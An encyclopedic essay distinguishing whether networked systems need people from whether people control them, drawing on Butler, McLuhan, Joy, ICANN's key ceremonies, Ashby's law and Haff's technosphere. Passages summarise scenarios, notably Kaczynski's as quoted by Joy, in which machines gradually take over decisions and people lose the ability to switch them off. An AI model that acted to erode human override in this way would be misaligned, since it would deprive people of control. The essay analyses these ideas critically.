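# Human obsolescence in networked machine systems: being needed and being in control

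## Where the question comes from

Human obsolescence in a networked machine system means that none of the system's functions requires people any longer. The philosopher Günther Anders gave a book that title in 1956, but the worry is much older. It covers both whether a system would keep working without people and whether people can change what it does, two questions that are easy to confuse.

A person can be needed by a system without controlling it, or control it without being needed. When a cable on the seabed breaks, it stays broken until a repair ship's crew mends it, so the network needs that crew. But the crew has no say over what the cable carries, who leases it or what anyone does with the data at either end. Someone who owns a house with an automatic thermostat can turn the heating off whenever she likes, though it would run all winter without her.

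### The layers of digital infrastructure

Digital infrastructure is everything that networked computing runs on, and it can be described in layers. The bottom layer is electrical power, which includes generating stations, transmission lines and substations. Line workers restore fallen lines after storms. The next layer is chips, which factories make by using light to print very fine patterns on silicon. The printing machines need constant attention, and the field engineers who recalibrate them are as much a part of the system as the machines are. Data centres house and cool thousands of chips, and technicians there replace failed drives. Cables connect the data centres to each other and to everybody else, and splicers on repair ships fuse the glass fibres when they break.

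The upper layers are less tangible. Software includes operating systems and the shared libraries of code that thousands of other programs borrow. Each library has a maintainer, often a volunteer, who decides which proposed changes go in. Services are what users actually meet, such as search, payments and storage, and behind a payment service there is usually an engineer on call whose phone rings at night when transactions start to fail. (The picture of a stack is a simplification. Power grids run on software too, so the bottom layer rests partly on one near the top.)

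### Automation and AI agents

Automation could change or eliminate any of these jobs. The *Automation* chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's 2003 design standard defines the term as "the independent accomplishment of a function by a device or system" when a human previously performed that function. An autopilot fits this definition, as does a telephone exchange that connects calls without an operator.

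That definition concerns who performs a function. The FAA addresses who is in charge in a separate rule, which requires automated systems to keep the user in the command role because the user is responsible for the task and automation sometimes fails. The rule would be unnecessary if people automatically stayed in command when a machine took over the work. Other rules in the chapter call for a means of override, except where the user has too little time to decide, and forbid systems so reliant on automation that users can no longer recover from an emergency. The FAA also warns that people cannot stay aware of a system's state by passively watching it, and that they may eventually lose knowledge and skill if they are less involved. Handing over the work may therefore weaken people's control over it.

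A lot of older automation follows instructions that somebody fixed in advance. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) contrasts scripts, which are short lists of commands that a computer executes exactly as written, with AI agents, which can reason over information and adapt. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent perceives its environment, reasons about what to do, acts and observes the result, and repeats this loop until it reaches its goal or exhausts its budget. The agent's core is a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, which engineers have connected to a memory and to software tools.

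Suppose a shop's website has become slow. A script can restart the server every night. An agent with the goal of making the site fast again might read the server's logs, identify one database query as the likely cause, rewrite it, measure the effect, and try something else if the site is still slow. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* (2026) defines an agentic system by four conditions: it receives a goal instead of a specified task, chooses and uses its own tools, keeps track of its progress across many steps, and delivers a finished piece of work with no human intervening along the way. Someone still sets the goal and receives the result, but the definition doesn't specify how much that person could change while the system is working.

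Such systems are ordinary commercial products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) lists 30 of the most widely used and sorts them into chat assistants with tools, agents for use inside businesses, and agents that operate a web browser. It also cautions that the field's vocabulary may make the systems sound misleadingly human and hide the social arrangements around them. The first author to write on the subject took that risk deliberately.

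### Needed and subordinate: Butler and McLuhan

In June 1863, Samuel Butler, an English writer farming sheep in New Zealand, sent a letter titled *Darwin Among the Machines* to *The Press*, a Christchurch newspaper. He treated machines as a new kingdom of life, descended from the lever much as animals descend from simpler animals, but selected for their usefulness to people rather than by nature. Because machines were improving far faster than any animal ever had, he concluded that people were making their own successors, and that in time man would be to the machine what the horse and the dog are to man.

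He did not expect the successors to kill anyone. They would need people to feed them, repair them, work up their dead into new machines and, above all, make more of them. Until machines could reproduce by themselves they would be "entirely dependent upon man for even the continuance of their species", and he reasoned that they would therefore treat people well, as farmers on the whole treat cattle well. (He noticed that farmers also eat the cattle. Machines could not.)

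Being needed in this way gives people no authority over the machines. Butler wrote that more men every day were "bound down as slaves to tend them". He ended by calling for the destruction of every machine, and added that if anyone thought this impossible, the impossibility proved that human servitude had already begun. His argument suggests a useful way to test whether people control a system, by asking whether they could stop it if they tried, regardless of how much it depends on them.

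Nine years later he expanded the letter into *Erewhon* (1872), a novel about a country that has done away with its machines. The chapters on the subject are presented as extracts from the treatise that persuaded the inhabitants. *The Machines—Continued* considers the objection that people must be the masters, because a machine that stops serving them dies out. Part of the reply is that people also depend on machines. Without any tools or mechanical knowledge, humanity would be extinct in six weeks, so people cannot get rid of machinery altogether. The other part is about competition, which has this effect even if machines have no desires. Anyone who neglects machines or uses inferior ones falls behind those who do not, so a mill owner is free to refuse a better loom but may be ruined if he does.

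Another objection was that machines have no reproductive system. Butler answered that red clover has one even though it cannot reproduce without the bumblebee. The bee is part of the clover's reproductive system, and he saw no reason why people could not be part of the machines'. He also dismissed the reply that no steam engine ever built another, because each component has its own specialised makers and the engine is really "a city or society".

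Butler also listed the people who serve a machine. He compared the stoker to a cook for the steam engine, and the stoker in turn depends on colliers, pitmen, coal merchants, and the crews of the trains and ships that carry the coal. Tracing a machine's supplies back to the people who provide them works as well for a data centre as for a steam engine. The same chapter also describes a function that people and animals had already lost. A plough is powered by the food a man or a horse eats, while a steam engine burns its own fuel, so the engine removed a need for muscle and created a need for stokers. Butler also asked whether man might become a parasite on the machines, "an affectionate machine-tickling aphid". Unlike the bee, which the clover depends on, a parasite lives off a host that doesn't need it. Butler did not pursue the question.

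Butler wrote to Charles Darwin on 11 May 1872 that the theory was "obviously absurd" and that he had first developed it "for mere fun". He explained that his target was Joseph Butler's *Analogy of Religion* (1736), a defence of Christianity that argues from the course of nature, and not Darwin, as reviewers had supposed. In the *Preface to Second Edition* he described the machine chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". It is therefore wrong to quote him as a prophet. His disclaimer undercuts the idea that machines are living creatures, but it does not affect his point about the stokers or his point about competition, which never depended on the analogy.

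Marshall McLuhan, the Canadian media theorist, returned to the comparison with the bee ninety-two years after *Erewhon*. He knew the novel, and in *The Mechanical Bride* McLuhan (1951) credited Butler with seeing how quickly people who mind machines take on the machines' rigidity. In *Understanding Media* (1964), he wrote that man becomes "the sex organs of the machine world, as the bee of the plant world". He argued that people enable machines to breed and to evolve new forms, and that in return they receive wealth.

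McLuhan's reasons differ from Butler's. He held that every technology extends some part of the body, as the wheel extends the foot, and that the nervous system protects itself from the strain by going numb to the extension. People stop noticing the technology and adjust themselves to it. They become its servomechanism, a device that keeps correcting its own behaviour to follow a signal, as an executive follows his clock. In his view, anyone who uses such objects serves them. Later in the book, McLuhan (1964) says that men have "always" played the bee's part, so he did not think electricity or computers had caused the condition.

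McLuhan borrows this physiology from theories of disease and asserts, without testing it, that it applies to technology. He was also less fatalistic than his bee comparison suggests. "We can, if we choose, think things out before we put them out," he wrote of new media. If subordination is a kind of numbness, attention might cure it. But attention would help Butler's mill owner less, because he may see his situation clearly and still have to buy the loom.

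### Not needed: Joy

In Butler's letter and in McLuhan's book, people are subordinate to machines that cannot do without them. *Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000), a *Wired* essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, drops that dependence. Joy was alarmed by self-replication. He expected enough computing power for an intelligent robot by about 2030, and thought it only a small step from there to robots that make evolved copies of themselves. Butler had put this development in the remote future, and the safety of his domesticated humans depended on that delay. Machines that can make machines no longer need people to reproduce them, the role McLuhan had compared to a bee's.

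Joy drew on the roboticist Hans Moravec to describe what might follow. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space until prices rose beyond human reach. People who could not afford to live would die out, even if no robot wished them harm. Moravec allowed that governments could tax the robots' output and support people in style, perhaps for a long while. People the economy no longer needed would then survive because they still controlled taxation. Joy's own remedy, "relinquishment", was to give up the most dangerous lines of research, as the United States had given up biological weapons. This also depends on people being in control, and Joy thought the last chance to assert that control was approaching fast.

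John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid, replying to Joy, recalled the 1950s, when enthusiasts expected a nuclear power plant in every home and pessimists expected nuclear apocalypse. The comparison is a fair reason to doubt predicted dates, and Joy gave some. It is a much weaker objection to a conditional claim about what would happen to people if machines did everything better.

That conditional is the subject of the passage that first unsettled Joy. He found it in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil and learned only when he turned the page that its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but still thought the reasoning needed an answer. Kaczynski supposes that machines do everything better than people can, so that no human effort is necessary, and describes two possibilities. In one, people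 let machines make more and more decisions because the results are better, without anyone seizing or surrendering power. Eventually the decisions are too complex for anyone to make intelligently, and switching the machines off "would amount to suicide". In the other, humans keep control, but a tiny elite controls the large systems, everyone else is superfluous, and the elite decides whether they live or die.

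Both branches start from the same premise about human work, and they part only over who decides. Someone who knows that a system can run without people therefore does not yet know whether people are in charge of it, or which people. There are two questions to put to any such system:

Need: would it fail, within some stated time, if people stopped working on it?

Control: can people set, change or stop what it does, even against resistance?

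## What it means for a system to need people

The removal test for whether a system needs people is to take them away, leave everything else unchanged, and see what stops working and how soon. The result depends on what the system is for, how long one waits, and who or what could replace them, so a claim that a system needs people is vague unless it specifies all three.

### The removal test

An account of a system's need for people has to start with the purpose they serve. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes a debate about need between the political theorist Brian Barry and the philosopher David Wiggins. Barry held that every claim of need is short for "A needs X in order to Y", and that only Y matters morally. Wiggins replied that some human needs already include their purpose, since needing food means coming to harm without it.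 Whoever is right about people, digital systems have only the kind of need Barry described. A payment network needs engineers in order to clear payments, much as an arsonist needs a match in order to start a fire, and neither need by itself gives anyone a reason to help.

*To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) argues that a person needs something if, of two futures that share a past, her life would go worse, in a certain way, in the one without it. Colton imagines a traveller who wakes in the desert at sunset with only the shorts and T-shirt she is wearing. A campfire would save her, and so would warm clothes or a dune buggy. Wiggins had counted a thing as needed only if the person has it in every realistic future in which she escapes harm, so on his account she needs none of the three in particular. On Colton's account she needs a campfire because she would freeze without one, but she wouldn't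 need it if she had a coat in her bag.

A bank does not need its analysts for fraud checks if its software could take over tonight, but it does need them if the software would take a year to write and fraud would ruin the bank in a month. So "leave everything else as it was" means keeping the current equipment, stocks and rules, and counting only the substitutes that would arrive in time.

In April 2020 the board of ICANN, which coordinates the internet's names, had to consider what would happen if people the domain name system needs could not do their work. The system turns names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and cryptographic signatures let computers check that the answers are genuine. The signatures at the top of the system, the root, expire, so about four times a year a small group holds a ceremony in a secure facility in Virginia or California to unlock a master key and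 sign the material for the next three months. The pandemic had stopped many of them from travelling. According to ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020), if nobody held the next ceremony, checking would fail from July and names would stop resolving for users around the world.

The plan then ranked the options. The first was to hold the ceremony as usual, with at least three trusted outsiders present. The next was to use only outsiders who lived in the United States, and after that, only staff in Los Angeles. The last resort was to stop signing and persuade network operators everywhere to switch off checking, at a high risk of outages. According to *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19*, ICANN put seven people in the room, with staff holding the outsiders' credentials and the outsiders following remotely. The seven signed nine months of material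 instead of three.

Signing for longer tripled the time the root could go without a ceremony, without changing the work or who could do it. A system's designers therefore partly choose how soon it fails without people. The *Root zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the arm of ICANN that runs the root, normally forbids signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead. People still carry out the ceremonies. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026) records one on 12 November 2026 that covers the first quarter of 2027.

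Google has run removal tests on live systems. *Weathering the Unexpected* describes its yearly disaster drills, in which organisers break things on purpose and keep key staff from helping. In one drill, a data centre had to run on generators for a long time, and staff had to buy a lot of diesel without the usual approvers at headquarters. Google had a written procedure for emergency spending, but nobody at the site knew where it was, and an employee offered to put the six-figure bill on his own credit card. When the company first tested its emergency telephone plan, only one person found the plan and joined the right call. In the next drill more than 100 people found it, but the line could hold only 40. Someone who runs a removal test only on paper can count on a substitute that would fail or overlook one that would turn up.

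### Five kinds of need

The key ceremony is a case where a system needs people to *operate* it. The equipment works perfectly, but it will stop doing its job unless somebody comes.

The need for people to *repair* a system is less visible, because the system can run for a long time between faults. Open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, offers something close to a natural experiment, since its maintainers often leave. *Myth* (Nourry, Kondo and colleagues, 2024) examined 36,464 projects on the code-hosting site GitHub. It defined each project's core developers as the smallest group whose departure would put the project's survival at risk, and counted a developer as gone after a year without a contribution. About nine projects in ten had lost their whole core team at least once. Only 27% of those found a new core developer, and nearly always just one. These figures measure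 whether anyone still worked on the code, not whether it was still in use. An abandoned library may keep running inside other people's programs for years, and if someone then discovers a security hole in it, nobody is there to fix it.

Even a system that repairs itself may need people to *build its successor*. Ajeya Cotra, writing in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026, lists some of what it takes to add computing hardware: mining very pure quartz, making silicon wafers from it, etching the wafers into chips, and putting up the buildings and power sources the chips require. Robots might one day replace every failed part in a data centre from a storeroom, but if only people can make the parts, the data centre will still need people once the storeroom is empty.

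Systems also need people to *pay for and use* them. A free news site earns money from advertisements, and Osmonbekov (2026), in *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right*, points out that this business model assumes a human visitor. AI agents can read the page, but they cannot yet fully take part in the online economy, because nobody has settled how they should pay or who is liable for what they buy. Without human readers, the site could still serve pages, but its owner would eventually run out of money to keep it running.

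Finally, the law may require people to *authorise* what a system does. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) notes that regulations reserve many medical and legal services for human doctors and lawyers, even where the human is only "a veneer for AI decision-making". An online clinic whose software chooses the drug would still need a doctor to prescribe it. Company rules can have the same effect. During a simulated earthquake that cut off Google's headquarters, the system for tracking internal approvals switched to another site without trouble, but it was useless because the only people who could approve anything or change the list of approvers were at headquarters.

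### One person and the group

A system can need people as a group without needing any one of them. Suppose that 100 operators look after a network and that any 60 of them can keep it running. A consultant who removed each operator in turn, bringing each one back before removing the next, would find that the network never stopped. It would be a mistake to conclude that the network needs no operators, because it would stop if 41 of them were gone at the same time.

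Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, address the same problem in elections. When a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, the voters together decide the result even though no single vote is decisive. Chockler and Halpern count the smallest number of other changes, N, that would make one voter's choice decisive, and give that voter a degree of responsibility of 1/(N + 1). Five of the others would have to switch sides first, so each voter gets 1/6. In the network, 40 colleagues would have to leave before one of the remaining operators became indispensable, so each operator gets 1/41. With only 60 on the staff, each would get 1. These fractions are not shares of a total, since those of the 100 operators add up to about 2.4. They also don't account for how likely it is that 40 people will be missing on the same day.

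That omission mattered in 2020. Any three of the seven officers at each site can unlock the root's master key, so when all seven are available, each scores 1/5. Travel restrictions left the Virginia site with three officers living in the country, and ICANN observed that holding the ceremony with only them would leave no margin for illness. Each of the three would then score 1. The ceremony needed three officers both before and during the pandemic, so the scores would rise only because there were no spares.

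Programmers have their own measure, the truck factor, which is the number of developers who would have to leave before a project stalls. *Knowledge Islands* (2024) describes a common way of estimating it. The algorithm identifies the experts on each file, removes the developer who is expert on the most files, then the next, and stops when more than half the files have no expert left. The one-half threshold is a convention, though *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects* (2019) reports that the method's designers checked it by surveying the developers of 67 popular projects. The network of 100 operators has a truck factor of 41. Most of the projects that Nourry and colleagues studied relied on a single core developer, so for them there is little difference between needing the group and needing that person until somebody else volunteers.

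### Activity, employment, wages and usefulness

Machines now send most requests on the web, but that share does not show whether the web would work without people. The officers who unlock the root's key attend one or two ceremonies a year, each lasting an afternoon. They do almost none of the root's work, measured by hours or messages handled, but the signatures would expire if nobody did this work. Conversely, people could do nine-tenths of a job that idle machines could take over by morning. A rising machine share may be a reason to repeat the removal test, but it is not a substitute for the test.

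Employment and wages can mislead in the same way. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, sets out an economic model in which people go on working for pay after the economy has stopped needing them. He assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means knowing how to do every kind of work with enough computing power, and he assumes that computing power grows without limit. The amount of any kind of work done is then

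X = L + Q/α

where L is the human labour spent on it, Q the computing power spent on it, and α the computing power that replaces one unit of labour. Some work is a *bottleneck*: output cannot keep growing unless the amount of this work grows too, or its value rises without limit. Energy production is a likely example. The rest, perhaps including crafts and hospitality, is *supplementary*. Restrepo proves that machines eventually take on all the bottleneck work, because a fixed number of people cannot keep pace with growing computing power. If all work is a bottleneck, total output in the long run is

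Y = A(Q + H)

where Q is now all the computing power there is, H is all human labour measured by the computing power it would take to replace it, and A is a constant.

In a standard model of an economy before AGI, labour and computing power are multiplied, so output without labour is zero. The AGI model adds them, so setting H to zero reduces output by only AH. People earn AH in total, because their work saves computing power that somebody would otherwise have to pay for. Total wages end up at least as high as before AGI, provided that labour and computing power are the only scarce resources. But H stays roughly constant while Q grows. Restrepo cites estimates of up to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain and 10⁵⁴ for the economy's eventual capacity. Ten billion brains would supply about one part in 10²⁶ of that capacity. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of us stopped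 working today, but that in the AGI world "we would not be missed".

Fortune (2026) reported the argument as a claim that most jobs are not important enough to automate. Restrepo more cautiously calls this an "intriguing possibility". His critics dispute how far machines could replace people. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) answers that humans "will indeed be missed", because someone has to check what the machines produce and accept liability for it. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) instead supposes that computing power has a limit. If replacing people in an essential physical task would take more computing power than that limit allows, people keep the task. Either objection, if correct, would mean that people are still needed, but neither refutes the point that earning a wage does not prove a person is needed.

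Restrepo's result also concerns one function, the growth of the whole economy. He lists judicial work among the kinds that may be supplementary, but a court that lost its judges would still fail until somebody paid for machines to replace them, however fast the economy was growing.

People are useful to a system if it works better with them, but the system needs them only if it would fail without them, and someone has to decide what counts as failure. Suppose a help desk answers customers in two minutes with its human staff and in ten without them. If its contract allows fifteen minutes, the staff are useful but not needed. With the same staff and software, the desk would need them if the contract allowed only five.

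### Hard cases

The law may require a person's signature on a decision a machine has made. If the online clinic's doctor signed every prescription unread, the software would choose drugs just as well without her, but no pharmacist could legally supply them. The clinic would need her to issue valid prescriptions, but not to choose the treatment. This need is real because the test keeps current rules in place, though parliament could quickly end it without any advance in technology. Running the test again with the rule relaxed separates needs the rule creates from those that would remain without it. In 2020, ICANN's normal policy called for outsiders at the key ceremony, but its disaster procedure let staff take their place. Under that procedure, somebody had to be in the room, but it didn't have to be an outsider. Outsiders do make collusion harder, though, and ICANN worried that a ceremony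 without them might weaken trust in the key. It may therefore have needed them all along to produce signatures that others trust.

Someone who scrolls through a free social network does no work for it in the ordinary sense, and her leaving would make no noticeable difference to it. If all human users left, however, the advertisers would follow, and the company would fail when its money ran out. The network therefore needs its users as a group, both to use it and to supply the attention that advertisers pay for. Osmonbekov reports a marketing firm's warning that AI agents browsing the web can inflate engagement figures. Agents might therefore keep the money coming until advertisers found out that no people were seeing the ads.

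*A technician called once in ten years.* By this test, the system can do without the technician on almost any day. Philosophers distinguish a standing need, such as the human need for sleep, from one that is pressing now, and the system's need for her is a standing need that is rarely pressing. Colton adds that people need protections such as seat belts and vaccinations against dangers that may never come, and he measures such needs by how much safer the protection makes them. Suppose that in any year there is a one-in-ten chance of a fault only she can mend. Without her the system has a 90% chance of surviving the year, a 35% chance of surviving ten years and about a 4% chance of surviving thirty. Whether the system needs her is therefore best answered with a probability over a stated period. The DNS root has people in a similar position. Seven outsiders hold pieces of a key used for recovering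 the master key from its backups, and any five can put it together. Once a year each has to prove to IANA that they still have their piece.

*A system that would fail only after a generation.* A network with thirty years of spare parts, and machines that can fit them, does not need people within ten years but does need them within forty. The claim that "the network no longer needs people" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies a period. The people the network will need in forty years may not have been born yet, so it also needs somebody to teach them, even if the teachers never work on the network themselves. The test is also much less reliable over such a long period. ICANN could assume that nothing else would change in the eleven weeks to July, but over forty years the machines, the laws and the uses of the network will all change, so the answer depends mostly on guesses about what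 could replace people by then.

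## What it means to control a system, and why it is not the same as being needed

To control a system is to be able to set, change or stop what it does, even against resistance. Suppose software runs the pumps at a town's waterworks and adds the chlorine. A supervisor sets what the software does by choosing the chlorine level, changes it by raising the level during a flood, and stops it by shutting the main valve. Resistance can be automatic. If the software treats the fall in pressure as a fault and reopens the valve, it undoes her decision just as a hostile colleague would. Technosphere Magazine's *Taking on the Technosphere* describes something similar on a larger scale. When part of a power grid goes down, many people and automatic machines start working to restore it at once. This is welcome after a storm, but somebody who had switched that part off on purpose would have to overcome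 the same effort.

Control is always over something in particular. The supervisor may decide how much chlorine goes into the water but have no influence on what the town charges for the water.

### Four conditions of control

Suppose the software at a water treatment plant starts adding far too much chlorine one night. To stop it, the supervisor first needs *information*. If her only reading comes from the software that made the mistake, it may look normal, so she needs a separate sensor, or a water sample and a test kit. She also needs *time*. If the water reaches the first houses in forty minutes and she takes an hour to find the fault, she will be too late to prevent the accident.

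Then she needs the *means* to act, such as a valve that she can close and the software cannot reopen. Permission to close it is useless if its motor responds only to the software. Finally, she needs a *workable alternative*, such as a reservoir holding a day's supply. Without one, closing the valve would leave the hospital dry, and she might reasonably decide to let the bad water through. Kaczynski imagined people who could not switch off their machines without killing themselves. They had the means to act but no workable alternative. Butler's mill owner had a milder form of the same problem.

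These conditions can partly make up for one another, since a bigger reservoir also gives her more time. None of them depends on whether she is needed to run the waterworks.

### How many responses a controller needs

The means of control have a mathematical limit, which the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby explained with a game. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, imagines two players, D for disturbance and R for regulator, with this table in front of them:

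| D's move | R plays α | R plays β | R plays γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | b | a | c |
| 2 | a | c | b |
| 3 | c | b | a |

D picks a row. R sees the choice and picks a column, and the letter where the row and column meet is the outcome. If R wants *a*, she answers row 1 with column β, row 2 with α and row 3 with γ, and gets it every time. She could get *b* or *c* just as reliably, so she has complete control of the outcome. If she could only play β, D's choice would determine the outcome.

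No outcome appears twice in any column of this table, so R can never get the same result by giving the same answer to two different disturbances. For every table of this kind, Ashby proves that if D has r moves and R has c, at least r/c different outcomes will get through. Nine disturbances and three responses leave at least three outcomes. With logarithms, which turn the division into a subtraction, this becomes the law of requisite variety:

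V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

where V is the logarithm of the number of possibilities. To hold the outcome to a single value, R needs at least as many responses as there are disturbances. The law is a theorem about rectangular tables and owes nothing to experiment, so no new device can break it.

A new device can change the table, though, so that each outcome appears k times in a column. One response can then deal with k disturbances, and the minimum falls by log k. *The Law of Requisite Variety* attributes such reductions to buffering. A reservoir is a buffer because it absorbs leaks and morning surges in demand that somebody would otherwise have to handle one by one. An off switch is the extreme case, because the same response turns the system off whatever has gone wrong. Stopping a system therefore takes much less skill than steering it, provided that the people who rely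 on it can manage while it is off.

Ashby also asked how far a dictator can control a country. By his law, Hitler's control of Germany, commonly called total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more", because one man can produce only one man's responses. This limit applies to what a dictator can regulate in person. Ashby then adds a controller, C, who tells the regulator, R, which outcome to aim for. If R regulates perfectly and obeys, C has complete control and needs only as many orders as there are outcomes to choose from, however many disturbances R has to deal with. The owner of a thermostat is in C's position, because she turns one dial and doesn't have to think about draughts. Automation can therefore increase a person's control, as long as the machine does what she asks and she would notice if it didn't.

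### The right to decide and the power to decide

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole model bosses who depend on better-informed subordinates. They define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. A boss with formal authority can always overrule her subordinate, but she will refrain if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly what she wants, because on her own she might pick something worse.

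Suppose a manager approves equipment purchases for a company that runs data centres. Each week a planner studies the options and proposes one. The manager has time to investigate the options properly in one week out of ten, while the planner finds out what each is worth in nine weeks out of ten. Seven times in ten, the purchase the manager likes best is also best for the company and brings it £100,000. The other three times, it makes his own job easier and brings the company nothing.

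Over 100 weeks, she will make her own choice in 10. In another 81, the planner will know the answer and she will sign what he proposes. In the remaining 9, neither of them will know the answer and they will buy nothing. The company's records will show 91 purchases with her signature, but the planner will have chosen 81 of them, and about 24 of those will have been worthless to the company.

She has not been careless. If she refused everything she had not checked, the company would lose about fifty-seven good purchases to avoid twenty-four useless ones. Refusal would pay only if each useless purchase did more than about £233,000 of damage. In the notation of the model, her expected gain per week is

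EB + (1 − E)eαB − g(E)

where E is the chance that she is informed (0.1), e the chance that he is (0.9), α the chance that they prefer the same purchase (0.7), B the value of the right one, and g(E) the cost of her investigations. Her own decisions contribute £10,000 a week and his contribute £56,700.

She could try to check more often. But the planner investigates partly in the hope of getting his way, and the more she overrules him, the less he bothers. Aghion and Tirole show that the best number of subordinates always leaves the boss overloaded, since a boss with no time to interfere can make a believable promise not to. (Promising to spend the afternoon playing golf would be pleasanter, they remark, but nobody could rely on it.)

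If software takes the planner's place and makes 1,000 proposals a week, that reason for leaving it alone disappears, because software needs no encouragement. But if she can investigate only five of the thousand, E falls from 0.1 to 0.005, even before her attention starts to drift in the way the FAA warned of. She can still refuse any proposal, but in practice she decides only one in 200.

### The four combinations

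Need and control can combine in four ways.

| | In control | Not in control |
|---|---|---|
| **Needed** | A skilled operator who owns the plant | A gig worker directed by software |
| **Not needed** | A shareholder who does no work | A person with neither function nor say |

A person can be needed by a system without controlling it, and can control it without being needed. Imagine a woman who owns a small hydroelectric plant and is the only person who understands how to run it. The plant would fail without her, and she can set its output or shut it down as she pleases. Cases like hers make need and control easy to confuse. If she sold the plant and stayed on to run it, it would need her as much as before, but the buyer could give her orders. She could instead keep the plant and train a successor, and then she would still be in charge even though the plant no longer needed her.

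A gig worker delivers meals for an app that chooses his orders and route and sets his pay. The company needs its couriers as a group, but losing him would barely affect it. He has some control over his own work, since he can turn down a delivery or log off, but he has no control over how the app sets the rates.

A company no longer needs a shareholder whose money it has already spent, but she can still replace the directors if she holds most of the votes. A pensioner with forty shares isn't needed either, and isn't really in control. According to Aghion and Tirole, shareholders have formal authority only over specific matters such as mergers, changes to the corporate charter and the election of directors. The board may itself be controlled by the top executives, who often approve whatever the divisions propose without scrutiny. Having many owners can make this worse, because each of n equal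 partners receives only 1/n of what better checking would earn and so has less reason to check.

The last case is that of a refugee who is not allowed to work or vote in the country where she lives. A computer system calculates her rations. The Tyee's *We Built Technosphere Now We Must Resist* (2024) quotes a harsh description of people who cannot work as "broken parts" that the larger system in effect discards. The refugee may still eat well if those in charge are generous, but she cannot make them continue.

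### Haff's technosphere

The phrase about broken parts comes from Peter Haff, a physicist by training who taught geology and engineering at Duke University. He thought that nearly everyone is in the position of the gig worker. He proposed that geologists recognise a new sphere of the Earth alongside the air, the water, the rock and the living world. This *technosphere* consists of the world's technology together with its cities, farms, corporations, governments and most of its people. Haff (2014), in *Humans and technology in the Anthropocene*, summed up its behaviour in six rules:

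1. *Inaccessibility.* Large components of the technosphere cannot directly influence the behaviour of their human parts.
2. *Impotence.* Most people cannot significantly influence large technological systems.
3. *Control.* A person cannot control a technological system that has more behaviours than he has.
4. *Reciprocity.* A person can interact directly only with systems of his own size.
5. *Performance.* Most people must do at least some tasks that keep the technosphere supplied and running.
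6. *Provision.* The technosphere must give most people surroundings in which they can survive and function.

Haff's rule of performance concerns whether the system needs people, while his rules of impotence and control concern whether people have power over it. His rule of provision resembles Butler's prediction that machines would look after people as farmers look after cattle, and for the same reason. *Hierarchical Transitions + the Rules of the Technosphere* reproduces a passage from Haff's 2014 paper in which he calls people "essential but, nonetheless, subordinate parts". He adds that they can influence the technosphere, but that it will tend to resist attempts to compromise its function.

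He also estimated how much people depend on the technosphere in return. About ten million people lived on Earth before technology, and the population is now approaching ten billion, so roughly 999 of every 1,000 people owe their existence to technological systems. This seems a better reason to doubt that people are in control than any of the six rules, because almost nobody could survive switching off the whole technosphere, even if there were a way to do it.

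In *Technosphere*, Haff (2023) restated the theory with fewer rules and more emphasis on energy. He argued that every system has the intrinsic purpose of ensuring its own survival, meaning a physical property and not a form of consciousness. The system enables, compels or rewards its parts to serve that purpose, and people are "obligate participants" in securing the energy and materials it uses. (In biology, an obligate parasite cannot live without a host.) The technosphere also needs people. Haff thought that as energy use keeps rising, side effects such as new pathogens and cyber weapons may come too fast for people to adjust. People would then fail to do their part, and the technosphere would lose its coherence. When Hörl and Haff discussed the idea in an interview, Haff said that the technosphere depends "completely on human functionality, but we are in its grip". He accepted that people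 may have authority locally, but said that on the large scale they are like a molecule carried along by a wave.

Haff bases this argument on Ashby's law. The technosphere has kept itself going worldwide for years, although nobody understands how it works as a whole. Haff infers that it must have more modes of behaviour than its supposed controllers know about or could regulate, and so is largely beyond human control. This inference is weaker than it looks, because Ashby's law counts only the disturbances that would push an outcome away from somebody's target, and most of what a large system does may not affect that target. The waterworks supervisor can set the chlorine without responding to every tap in town. Haff's rule of control also compares the system with a single person. A ministry with ten thousand staff has far more possible responses than any one of them, and it needs fewer responses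 of its own if it has obedient regulators below it. The rule is convincing only for one unaided person who wants to control everything the system does.

Haff's method may also have produced part of his result. Renn explains in *Metamorphosis of the technosphere* that Haff borrowed it from statistical physics, where researchers describe a system only by its collective behaviour, as one might describe a motorway by the density of cars and ignore each individual car. That works well for predicting a traffic jam. But a description that leaves out individuals cannot show that none of them has any influence, because it would leave out even an official who could close the road.

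### The objection from collective action

Jonathan Donges, Wolfgang Lucht and their colleagues, who study the Earth's climate, life and societies as one system, thought Haff had gone too far. In *The technosphere in Earth system analysis* (2017), they grant that technology constrains people. For instance, owners of coal mines and oil fields want to recover their investments, which slows any change to renewable energy. But Donges and his colleagues see "at best mixed evidence" that technology develops independently of what people intend. Their counterexamples are the worldwide ban on CFCs (refrigerant gases that damage the ozone layer) and Germany's decision to give up nuclear power.

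Donges and colleagues argue that Haff compared the wrong things. He compared the power of individuals with that of large-scale technology and, unsurprisingly, found individuals weaker. They place governments, bureaucracies and other institutions between the two. Individuals influence these institutions, which have *macro-agency*, a collective ability to direct and transform technology. Macro-agency arises from many connected individuals and is not an independent will. It is also slow, because institutions have their own rules and histories. People can reflect on where technology is taking them and act differently as a result. Donges and colleagues think the most basic fault in Haff's theory is that it treats this reflection as making no difference.

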